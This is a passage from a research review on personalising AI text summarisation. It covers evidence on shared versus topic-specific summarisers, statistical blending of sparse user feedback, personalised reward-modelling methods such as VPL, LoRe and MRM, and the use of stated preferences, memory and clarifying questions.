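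That is good evidence that a shared model can handle unfamiliar material, but Stiennon and colleagues used only forums the general public can understand, which left out most specialist subjects. News is also easy to summarise, since labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

### Capacity and coverage

Topics are a smaller problem than readers because only differences between readers cause error that no shared model can remove. If all readers had the same needs, better training could reduce all of the error, even if what counted as important varied greatly from topic to topic.

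A shared model needs enough capacity to summarise a drug trial differently from a murder investigation, and training data that covers enough subjects. The systems of 2019 had too little of both. The three DUC collections contain only 139 sets of documents in total, too few for DeepTD to learn a general policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

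Large language models start with far more knowledge of language and news, because they learn from a huge range of text before anyone trains them to summarise. Even BERT seems to have given Böhm's reward model a head start, since 500 articles would be very few for learning about both from scratch.

### Language models across subjects

Recent studies test general language models on many subjects without training them for each one. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared eight summarisers on news, medical papers, government reports, interviews, meetings and booking conversations. They listed the kinds of fact that matter in each, such as treatments in medical papers and decisions in meetings, and checked how many of these key facts each summary contained.

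On English texts, summaries by three leading models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) included 52.5% of the key facts on average. Those by BART, an older model that needs training on example summaries, included 25%. The newer models also performed more consistently across different kinds of text, scoring 88 to 89 on a measure of stability, compared with 79 for BART. Their omissions were spread across subjects rather than concentrated in one or two.

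Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In blind comparisons, annotators ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but rated GPT-5.4's and Claude's as more coherent.

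The researchers also looked at 24 samples from each of five kinds of material. The table shows how much higher the human summaries scored for informativeness than the models' average, on a five-point scale. Crowd workers wrote new summaries for the same samples, in case the models had seen the existing ones in training.

| Material | Original human summaries | Newly written summaries |
|---|---|---|
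| Chinese web novels | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Research papers, for general readers | +0.34 | +0.43 |
| News, several articles per event | +0.38 | +0.44 |
| Research talks on video | +0.35 | +0.39 |
| EU laws, in 24 languages | +0.45 | +0.51 |

The gap between the models and the people who wrote the new summaries is fairly even across different kinds of material, which suggests that unfamiliar topics are not the models' main weakness. The gap is widest for EU law, but some of that may come from the less common languages. The people were also not chosen for expertise in these subjects, so their lead probably doesn't come from specialist knowledge.

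Telling the models more about the material helped slightly. When the models were given a one-sentence instruction to summarise, human summaries won on informativeness 75% of the time. This fell to 71% when the models were given guidance on the type of text and what makes a good summary of it. The difference is small for a test with 120 samples, but we would expect a drop if part of the problem is knowing what a given kind of summary should contain.

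In *References Matter* (2025), by contrast, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents and typically scored language models higher than human writers. The quality of the human summaries may explain some of the conflict between studies. In either case, the general models were competitive with people without special training on the material.

Results from hospitals are similar. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from several departments of a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Clinicians who didn't know the source gave both kinds a median total of 14 out of 15. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the model's summaries in 85% of cases and the physicians' in 95.5%. Discharge summaries have a settled purpose and format, which probably makes it easier for one system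 to serve several departments.

### Putting the purpose in the request

A shared model can also respond to differences between readers if those differences appear in the request. In query-focused summarisation, the user supplies a question along with the text. *ReSUM* (2026) describes such a system for meetings. One component finds the parts of the transcript that bear on the question, and another writes a summary from the question and those parts alone. If an engineer asks which design the team chose and an accountant asks what it will cost, the same model gives them different summaries of the same meeting without needing any information about who they are.

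A stated purpose also makes people agree more. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had used. In one condition, people covered whatever they thought most important, and in the other, their summaries had to answer three questions that other workers had written about the article. The table shows the average number of sentences per article that received each number of votes out of five.

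| Votes | No questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Without questions, about 12% of the sentences that anyone chose had majority support (0.63/5.41). With questions, 31% did. So some of the apparent difference between readers disappears when they have the same task. A developer can get this benefit by asking users what the summary is for, without building a profile of each one.

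But most of the disagreement remained, even though the questions were specific, such as when an auction took place. Some of it may be harmless, since two different sentences can answer the same question. A broader request leaves more room for choice. For *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), five people per article picked sentences about a stated aspect of a news story. Their selections differed a lot from a generic summary, so the request did change which sentences they considered important. Yet all five agreed on only about 7% of the selected sentences, and in pilot studies people were often unsure how notable a fact had to be to be included.

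### Where topics still cause trouble

What is important in a text does vary with the topic, as was argued in 2019. Min and colleagues report that when two examiners compared lists of key facts for 150 documents, they preferred lists tailored to the kind of text over generic ones 75% of the time. But GPT-4o drafted the tailored lists for all six kinds of text, using a description of what matters in each. A shared model can therefore adapt to the topic if it has the right information, so topic dependence alone is no longer a good reason to train a separate summariser for each subject.

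Some specialist material remains hard to summarise because there is little agreement about what a summary should contain. The experts in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* agreed much less about astrophysics discussions than about meetings. More training data can't teach a model a convention that the field doesn't have. Specialists may also want a judgement about the evidence. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), a reviewer praised a summary for helping readers "interpret the data as a clinician" instead of just quoting it. Developers had optimised the competing AI system for summarising medical literature, so training for the subject may not be enough to provide that judgement.

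Which details matter can also vary from case to case within a field. Reviewers in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* thought a history of drug-resistant bacteria in the urine mattered for a patient with abdominal pain. For a patient who had fallen, they wanted to know about an irregular heartbeat, which could have caused dizziness. A general model can make these connections because the record contains both the patient's complaint and history. The study's model sometimes missed them, but so did physicians, and reviewers preferred the model's summary in some of these cases.

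Summarising is harder when neither the documents nor the request reveals the summary's purpose. *Query-Focused Extractive Summarization for Sentiment Explanation* (2025) recounts Sparck Jones's 1998 observation that researchers paid less attention to purpose than to the input or the output. Min and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own test, which has one list of key facts for all medical papers, although some readers want to know about treatments and others about how a disease spreads. If a family doctor and a public health official upload the same paper and type "summarise this", a good general model could write either summary, but it has to guess which one each needs.

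## How can a system learn one person's preferences from little feedback?

Few people will answer more than a handful of questions before they get their summary. Their answers are a noisy guide to what they want, but the average of other people's preferences may be wrong for them, so a system has to decide how much weight to give the answers and how much to give the average. It can also use what it has learned from other people to infer more from each answer.

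### The average user and the noisy individual

Suppose a system has to estimate, as a number, how much a reader values political background in a summary. Readers' true values vary around a mean m with variance 1, and m is known from many earlier users. Each piece of feedback equals the reader's true value plus a random error with variance 4.

If the system ignores the feedback and uses m for everyone, its average squared error is 1, the variance between users. If it uses only the average of the reader's n observations, the error is 4/n, because averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. The two errors are equal at four observations. With fewer, m is a better estimate on average than the reader's feedback alone.

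A blend works better than either:

estimate = w × (average of the reader's observations) + (1 − w) × m

The error in the observations has nothing to do with how unusual the reader is, so the expected squared error of the blend is

w² × 4/n + (1 − w)² × 1

This is smallest when w = n/(n + 4), which gives an error of 4/(n + 4).

| Observations | Error of the mean | Error of the personal average | Best w | Error of the blend |
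|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With four observations, the mean and the reader's own average have equally large but unrelated errors, which partly cancel out, so the blend has half the error of either. The weight on the reader's own average has to grow with the amount of feedback. In this example, a fixed half-and-half blend, like APRIL's, would have an error of 1.25 after one observation, which is worse than the mean alone. After 20 observations its error would be 0.30, which is worse than the reader's own average alone.

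These figures are averages over all readers. At first, the blend can serve unusual readers badly, although they have the most to gain from personalisation. For a reader whose true value is 3 above the mean, the blend has an expected error of 4.2 after two observations, compared with 2 for the reader's own average.

The system also needs accurate values for the two variances. Suppose readers barely differ, with a variance of 0.1, but the system uses 1. After two observations, personalisation makes the estimate worse, because the blend has an error of 0.27, compared with 0.1 if the system used the mean for everyone.

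More feedback from a single session can't remove an error that all the answers share. A reader who is tired or distracted, for example, may give answers that are all off in the same direction. If each answer has an error variance of 4, and 1 of those 4 units is common to the whole session, the average of n answers has an error variance of 1 + 3/n, which stays above 1 however many questions the reader answers. Collecting answers on different days would reduce the shared error, but the reader may learn more about the subject in the meantime and want something different.

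Describing a person's taste in summaries also takes more than one number. APRIL, for example, had to estimate 200 weights from ten choices. Later methods use other people's data to reduce how much they have to learn about each new person.

### A vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called VPL, which describes each user by a short list of numbers, z, that nobody observes directly. VPL trains two neural networks together. An encoder reads a few of a user's choices and produces a range of plausible values for z. A reward model then uses z to score each output, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability of each choice.

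Training maximises the following, averaged over users:

E[log P(the user's choices | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is a fixed distribution that describes a user before any feedback. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far q is from p. The first part favours values of z that predict what the user chose. The second part penalises moving q away from p, so its effect is similar to that of the mean m in the blend. The model needs no retraining for a new user, because the encoder computes z directly from their choices. The only requirement beyond those of ordinary RLHF is that the data must record which choices came from the same person.

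Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users of two types, one preferring the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Given two to eight of a user's choices, VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of that user's other choices, compared with 49.8% for a shared reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

However, the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which pushes a shared model's accuracy towards chance. In a smaller experiment, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the two in between. VPL predicted every choice correctly. The shared model scored 63% on the pairs that divided the users but 95% when the data also included pairs they agreed on. VPL's measured advantage was therefore 37 points or 5, depending on whether the pairs they agreed on were included.

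VPL was fairly robust to careless answers. It still beat the shared model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder. When they reversed half, the choices contained no information about the user, and VPL did about as well as the shared model.

The scale of these rewards can vary arbitrarily between users, which makes it harder to train another model on them. One user's scores might range from 0 to 50 and another's from 0 to 1. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the output's Borda count for that user (its average chance of being preferred to another output), which puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1.

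The encoder can also fail by giving everyone nearly the same z. This keeps the KL penalty close to zero, and it costs little accuracy when a few choices say little about the user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, cite this collapse as a weakness of VPL when feedback is scarce. Their own encoder turns each choice into a separate guess about the user, with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and gives more weight to the confident guesses:

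combined mean = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

combined variance = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

If one choice gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and another gives an estimate of 4 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 1.6 instead of the simple average of 2.5. The same rule produces the blend above, where m has variance 1 and each observation has variance 4.

One drawback is that the combined variance falls with every new choice, even if the choices conflict. If two choices give estimates of 0 and 10, each with variance 1, the combined estimate is 5 with variance 0.5, although neither choice supports a value near 5. A later step partly makes up for this by comparing the user with several shared styles of preference, such as a liking for concise or formal answers, each with its own score for every output. When the styles that fit the user give different score gaps for a pair of outputs, the system makes a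 less confident prediction. For example, if two equally weighted styles give gaps of +3 and −1, the average gap of 1 would normally mean a 73% chance that the user chooses the first output, but the system predicts 65%.

### Weighted sums of shared components

Another approach assumes that everyone cares about the same few qualities but gives them different weights:

r_u(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + w_Kφ_K(y)

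The components φ₁ to φ_K are scoring functions that the system learns from many users, and the weights w are specific to user u. For a new user, the system keeps the components fixed and learns only the weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took this idea from recommendation systems. Users' scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible response. If two components explain all the scores, every row is a mixture of the same two rows. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, hence the name LoRe (low-rank reward modelling). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also builds each person's reward from shared features and personal weights.

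Suppose there are two components, one scoring how well a summary covers the basic facts of the Kennedy assassination and the other how well it covers the political background. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so a reader who puts weight w on background puts 1 − w on basic facts. The reader chooses between two summaries three times. For each choice, the table shows the chosen summary's score minus the rejected one's on each component, and the resulting gap in reward.

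| Choice | Basic facts | Background | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +3 | 4w − 1 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | 3w − 2 |
| 3 | +3 | −1 | 3 − 4w |

The reader gave up basic facts for background in the first two choices and did the opposite in the third. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice for any value of w.

| w | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
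| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 73% | 20% |
| 0.72 | 87% | 54% | 53% | 25% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 19% |

The best fit is a weight of about 0.72, so this reader seems to care more about background. But the evidence is weak, because a reader with equal weights would make the same three choices 20% of the time, compared with 25% for the best fit. If earlier users had an average weight of 0.5 with a variance of 0.1, combining that with the three choices gives an estimate of about 0.60.

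This can change which summary the reader gets. Suppose summary X scores two points higher than summary Y on basic facts and one point lower on background. With equal weights, the reader has a 62% chance of preferring X. With a weight of 0.72 on background, the chance falls to 46%, so a system that relied on the three choices alone would switch to Y. With a weight of 0.60, the chance is 55%, and the system would stay with X until it had more evidence.

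LoRe fits a new user's weights to their choices without pulling them towards the average user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, let the weights take any value but penalise large ones, maximising

Σ log P(choice | w) − (β/2) × Σ wₖ²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This prevents a few choices from producing extreme weights, but it pulls the weights towards zero, where all responses get the same score. Before any feedback, a new user therefore looks indifferent to everything instead of looking like an average user.

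Shenfeld and colleagues also choose each question to be as informative as possible. Their system finds the kind of response pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the weights that still seem plausible, then writes responses to match. In the Kennedy example, all three choices were between more basic facts and more background. If the weights didn't have to add up to 1, the next question would compare a summary that is strong on both with one that is weak on both, since the earlier answers give little information about how strongly the reader cares about the two together.

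With simulated users, five answers were enough for this method to predict choices better than a standard reward model. Real people preferred its responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. As with APRIL, beating a default doesn't show that the benefit came from personalisation.

Bose and colleagues measured how often LoRe predicted new users' choices correctly.

| Users | Choices from each new user | Shared model | LoRe |
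|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Labellers of Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suited LoRe unusually well because each one's preferences were a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, the structure LoRe assumes. When the researchers made these users more alike, the gain fell from 6.9 to 3.0 points.

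The other two groups were real people. PRISM is a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on responses from 21 language models. A gain of ten points from about four choices would be remarkable, but a later test didn't reproduce it. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe again on the same two datasets. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe scored 68.6% and a shared model scored 67.8%. On PRISM, LoRe scored 63.1% and the shared model scored 64.2%. Compared with the original experiments, the shared model did better, especially on Reddit, and LoRe did much worse on PRISM. It isn't clear why the results differ, but the later ones are easier to believe, given how little the three choices in the Kennedy example revealed.

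The Reddit labellers are also an unpromising group for personalisation. OpenAI trained them to judge summaries by a common standard, so much of their remaining disagreement may be noise.

### Which users the components need

A system can learn a component only if its users' choices reveal it. Suppose every earlier user gave equal weight to basic facts and background. A summary that scored 3 on facts and 1 on background would be worth 2 to all of them, and so would one that scored 1 and 3, so the system could never tell the two apart, however many choices these users made. Users with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would value the first summary at 2.6 and the second at 1.4. If the system had choices from both kinds of user and knew their weights, it could work out both component scores.

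Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem, partly to explain why some studies find that personalised methods beat shared ones and others don't. Let λ_u be user u's true weights, and let g be the error in the system's component scores for some response. The resulting error in that user's reward is λ_u · g, the weighted sum of the component errors. Kang's condition concerns the average of its square over users and responses:

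E[(λ_u · g)²]

This average must stay above some positive number for every mistaken set of components that would lead to worse recommendations, even when the system has the weights almost exactly right. Any mistake that matters must therefore affect somebody's choices. Kang calls this condition "decision-relevant" user diversity because it ignores mistakes that never change anyone's best response.

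It is enough for the users' weights to vary in every direction, so that every combination of components matters to at least one user. This requires at least as many users as components. The condition isn't strictly necessary, since some combinations may never affect which response is best.

Kang measures success by regret, the value users lose when the system gives them a response it wrongly thinks is best. If the diversity condition holds, a simple system that keeps refitting its model to the choices so far has bounded regret, meaning the total loss never exceeds a fixed limit, however long people use it. If the condition fails, every system in a broad class can face users for whom the total loss keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand interactions and a million. A system can therefore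 still learn without diversity, but more slowly.

The theorem also assumes that each user's best response is better than all the others by some minimum amount. This is doubtful for summaries, where near-ties are often common. The assumption may also contribute more to the result than the diversity condition does. Kang's result for learning from a fixed set of existing choices reaches its fast rate with this gap and some technical conditions, without a separate diversity assumption. If every user has a clear favourite, two models that give nearly the same scores for all users must recommend the same responses, so it is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail. If so, the claim that diversity is necessary adds little in practice, although diverse users still help in learning the components.

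The theorem covers a fixed set of users, so it doesn't guarantee good results for a new user with an unfamiliar mixture of weights. Kang's main simulation had ten users and ten components, and ran for 400,000 interactions. Nearly all of the loss came early, as the theorem predicts, but this is evidence about building the shared components, not about learning a new person's weights from ten choices.

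### A starting point that adapts quickly

LoRe did worse than a shared model on PRISM, and a likely reason is that it had to learn each new user's weights from scratch. Cai and colleagues propose Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which keeps the weighted sum of components but also learns the best starting weights. This is meta-learning, in which a system is trained to adapt to many users so that it can adapt quickly to the next one.

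In each round of training, the system splits a user's choices into a small part (10%) and a large part (90%). It starts from the shared weights w₀ and takes one small step towards fitting the small part:

w_u = w₀ − α × ∇L(w₀)

L is the loss, which is lower when the weights predict the choices better. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the step. The system then tests the adapted weights w_u on the large part and adjusts both w₀ and the components so that the same step would have given a lower loss there. For a new user, the system takes one or a few steps from the final w₀.

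In the Kennedy example, a single step of size 0.05 from equal weights would move the weight on background from 0.5 to 0.59. This is close to the 0.60 that came from combining the three choices with what was known about earlier users. Stopping after a short step has much the same effect as blending, because it keeps the weights near those of a typical user.

MRM also gives more influence in training to users whose choices remain hard to predict after the step. It multiplies each user's loss by

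1 / (1 + e^−(L − τ)/γ)

where τ is a threshold, set so that half the users in each training batch lie above it, and γ controls how sharply the influence changes. With γ = 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold keeps 73% of it, while one who is 0.5 below keeps 27%. This is meant to protect people with unusual tastes. But people who answer carelessly are also hard to predict, and extra attention to them would only fit noise. On PRISM, the reweighting raised accuracy for new users from 64.5% to 64.9%, and for the worst-predicted tenth of them from 37.2% to 37.9%.

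Cai and colleagues compared MRM with earlier methods on real people who had not taken part in training. All the models in this table start from the same version of an existing reward model.

| Method | PRISM (a few conversations each) | Reddit summaries (50 choices each) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |

MRM beat the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 points on the Reddit summaries. The paper also reports scores of 65.2% and 69.6%, but in those comparisons MRM started from a newer reward model than most of the other methods did. VPL, which had gained 25 points with two types of simulated user, gained nothing here.

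Learning the starting point accounts for most of the difference between MRM and LoRe. Without it, MRM's accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the shared model's. A poor method of personalisation can therefore be less accurate than a shared model, just as two noisy observations were worse than the mean in the opening example.

MRM improved only slightly when it went from one component to two, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With one component, all users with a positive weight rank the responses in the same order, because the size of the weight only changes how far apart their scores are. If allowing people to have different rankings helps so little, either these people mostly agree or their choices contain too little information to show how they differ.

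### Learning from groups of similar users

All these methods personalise the reward model. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change the next stage, in which developers use rewards to train the language model itself. A common method for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a batch of responses to the same request, and each gets a reward R. GRPO then calculates how far each response is above or below the batch average:

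advantage = (R − μ_batch) / σ_batch

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The personalised version, P-GRPO, instead compares each response with all the rewards so far for users of the same type:

advantage = (R − μ_type) / σ_type

Suppose the model writes two summaries for a specialist, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. The batch has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. P-GRPO instead compares the rewards with specialists' past rewards. If those have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantages are +1 and 0, because the first reward is above the specialists' average and the second equals it. For a newcomer, the same two rewards would give advantages of −1.5 and −2.5 if newcomers' past rewards had a mean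 of 0.8 and the same standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours the majority because it treats rewards from different kinds of user as interchangeable. But every response in a batch answers the same request for the same user, so GRPO never compares a specialist's rewards with a newcomer's. A formula in the paper shows more clearly what changes:

P-GRPO advantage = (σ_batch/σ_type) × GRPO advantage + (μ_batch − μ_type)/σ_type

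The last term is the same for every response in the batch, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The first term changes how much influence each request has. GRPO rescales the rewards in every batch to the same spread, so a request whose responses are all about equally good has as much influence as one whose responses differ greatly. Under P-GRPO, a batch has more influence when its rewards vary more than usual for that type of user.

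The main experiment used the film-viewing histories of about 6,000 real people. The researchers sorted them into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, then trained one model with P-GRPO and another with GRPO to pick the film each person watched next from four options. The paper reports two different sets of results. In one, P-GRPO is right 75.7% of the time and GRPO 71.9%. In the other, the figures are 65.8% and 63.8%. Both models received the person's profile and recent films, so the gain came from how P-GRPO used rewards in training. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned people to clusters at random.

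In the same experiment, a version of VPL was right 75.3% of the time, almost as often as P-GRPO. But its accuracy differed by 23 points between the best-served and worst-served clusters, compared with 11 points for P-GRPO.

P-GRPO works only if developers can sort people into meaningful types beforehand, and it doesn't learn from a few choices by each user. But knowing someone's type can replace some feedback. In the opening example, suppose a reader's type explains half of the variance between readers. Using the average for that type gives an error of 0.5 before the reader has answered anything, while the original blend needed four observations to reach that error. Blending the type's average with the reader's own observations gives an error of 4/(n + 8), or 0.40 after two observations instead of 0.67. A type that explains none of the variance, like the random clusters, doesn't reduce the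 number of questions the reader has to answer.

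## Is it enough to ask users what they want, or to remember it?

Users can describe their preferences to an assistant, or software can save what they said earlier and add it to the next request. Either way, the assistant doesn't have to learn those preferences from the user's choices. The information reaches the model as text in its context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. This steers the model without training it, so the model itself stays the same for everyone.

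Telling a model what you want can convey much more than choosing between two options. Someone who names one preference out of 1,000 equally likely ones conveys about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), as much as ten such choices made without error. But this works only if people know what they want and can say it, and if their words are in the model's context when they are relevant.

### How the information reaches the model

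Standing instructions are the simplest method. A user types a sentence such as "I know the basic history, so give me the politics" into a settings page, and the software adds it to every conversation. This suits a specialist who wants a summary of Kennedy's assassination. But the software also adds the sentence when the specialist asks about the French Revolution, which they may know nothing about. Standing instructions also contain only what the user thought of when writing them.

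A written profile describes the person more fully, including their work and interests. Users can write their own, or a language model can write one from a record of what they have read, watched or bought. The second method takes no effort from the user, but the model has to guess their reasons. Someone may have read ten articles about diabetes because they have it, or because they were writing an essay.

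Retrieval keeps the original conversations instead of a description. Software turns each past conversation and the new request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, and copies the closest passages into the context. The model gets the user's own words, but the closest passages may not contain the relevant preference. A request to summarise articles about Watergate may bring back an old conversation about Nixon and miss the one about Kennedy, in which the user asked for more political background.

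With automatic memory, the assistant writes short notes about the user during a conversation, and the software adds them to later conversations. This takes no extra effort from the user, but the notes leave out anything the user never mentions, and they can record a passing interest as a permanent one.

Asking clarifying questions is the only one of these methods that collects new information about the current request. Before summarising the Kennedy articles, an assistant could ask how much the reader already knows about the assassination, and the answer becomes part of the conversation. But each question takes the user some time, and the assistant may not ask the right one.

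### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Before rating any chatbot responses, participants in PRISM used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety were to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares seven of these sliders with the ratings that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 responses.

The survey's sliders showed little about how people differ, because most people gave similar answers. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factual accuracy 89. The survey also left out length, which was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. Among responses to the same request, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

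Participants who said a quality was a high priority tended to favour the models that other participants considered strong in it. But they didn't favour responses with more of the textual features the researchers used to represent that quality, such as the density of names and numbers for factual content. Those features may be poor measures, since most of them barely matched what participants perceived.

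Specific remarks were more informative. Participants could comment on each conversation in their own words, and those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ratings. The researchers then tested whether any of this information helped predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A shared model got 65.8% of pairs right.

| Change to the shared model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
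|---|---|
| Add the person's slider settings | −0.23 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add requests from the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a better shared model with no personal information | +1.11 |

The gain from comments is tiny and could be due to chance, since the researchers tried 12 sources of personal information. However, the test probably understates what comments can do. The researchers reduced the comments to a few codes, such as a request for a shorter answer, using rules that found only about a fifth of the requests about length. A language model that reads the full comments could use much more of what people wrote.

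### Descriptions and records of behaviour

Recommenders traditionally learn from clicks, purchases and ratings, so they allow a direct comparison between what users say and what they do. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) describes an early test in which people wrote short paragraphs about the kinds of film they liked and disliked, then named five films they liked and five they disliked. Language models were competitive when they had only this information about a user.

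*A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (2026) found that a language model given users' past reviews matched recommenders trained on roughly a million interactions. A review often gives reasons, whereas a click shows only that something attracted attention. But the million interactions come from a recommender's whole training set, not from one person, and the language model probably started with a good deal of knowledge about the items. So the result doesn't mean that one person's description tells us as much about them as a million of their own clicks.

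In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared written profiles with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar histories. The profiles predicted new users' preferences much better and remained competitive as the histories grew. They kept most of their value when a language model reduced them to a compact table of features. Combining text, table and behaviour worked best, so each contained information that the others lacked.

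Evidence from a streaming service is less favourable. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 of the service's users and used two kinds of profile to predict what they watched next from a catalogue of about 240,000 titles. One was an aggregate, the average of the embeddings of everything the person had watched. The other was an embedding of a language model's written summary of the same history. The same type of scoring network then ranked the catalogue for each profile.

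The researchers also tried using two summaries, one of recent viewing and one of the whole history. The table shows how many of the titles people went on to watch appeared in the top ten recommendations, relative to the aggregate profile.

| Profile | Everyone | Habitual viewers (82%) | Exploratory viewers (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written summary | −30.7% | −31.7% | +18.7% |
| Recent and full summaries | −21.6% | −22.4% | +14.3% |

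An average of embeddings stays close to the titles someone has watched, which helps if they want more of the same. A summary in words drops the titles and keeps the themes, so it can lead to something unfamiliar. The table's two gains for exploratory viewers could be due to chance, but the single summary's advantage was statistically significant on a measure that gives more weight to titles near the top of the list.

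Sabouri and colleagues called viewers exploratory if nothing they watched in the later period had appeared in their earlier history, and habitual if they had returned to at least one title. Some of the aggregate profile's advantage may therefore come from recommending things people had already seen. This matters for summarisation because readers rarely want a second summary of the same articles, which makes them more like the exploratory viewers.

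The written profiles also made recommendations less personal in one respect. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten fell by about 80%, and the recommended titles were more popular. The researchers suggest that language models have seen far more text about popular titles, so their summaries are biased towards them. Profiles written by users might avoid some of this, but the study tested only profiles that a model had inferred from what users watched.

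A service could in principle use written profiles only for exploratory viewers, but it would have to identify those viewers in advance. The researchers identified them only from what they watched later. People with short or varied viewing histories were more likely to be exploratory, but these signs were weak.

### Finding preferences by asking questions

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants can discover preferences that users don't volunteer. In the summarisation task, GPT-4o played a user with a text and a list of three hidden preferences. The assistant could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns, and the user answered truthfully. After each answer the assistant wrote a summary, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether it satisfied all three preferences. The test ended at the first success.

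The four assistants were small models that are now well behind the best ones. The table shows how often each succeeded with three preferences.

| Text | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 78% | 80% | 76% | 53% |
| Physics papers | 80% | 83% | 93% | 47% |
| Wikipedia articles | 67% | 71% | 76% | 64% |
| Patents | 80% | 64% | 60% | 44% |

Going from two preferences to three lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 cases. The average number of turns ranged from 3 to 7.5, counting each failure as ten turns.

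One of the news stories was about a dog that survived being hit by a car and buried in a field. The simulated reader wanted the medical details, the fundraising for the dog's treatment, and equal space for a similar story about a cat in Florida. The assistant first asked whether to focus on the dog's survival or on animal resilience in general, and the reader asked for the medical details. The assistant then asked whether those details should have a clinical or an empathetic tone, which had nothing to do with the other two preferences. Few assistants would think to ask about the cat, but a reader who saw a draft would notice it was missing.

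Tsaknakis and colleagues also tested this alternative, in which the simulated reader saw a draft at each turn and could comment on it instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% on patents and from 71% to 98% on Wikipedia articles. The researchers consider such active users unrealistic because people seldom keep up that much effort, though "say more about the fundraising" is an ordinary reaction to a draft. A larger problem is that the simulated reader could check the draft against a list of its preferences, which real readers don't have.

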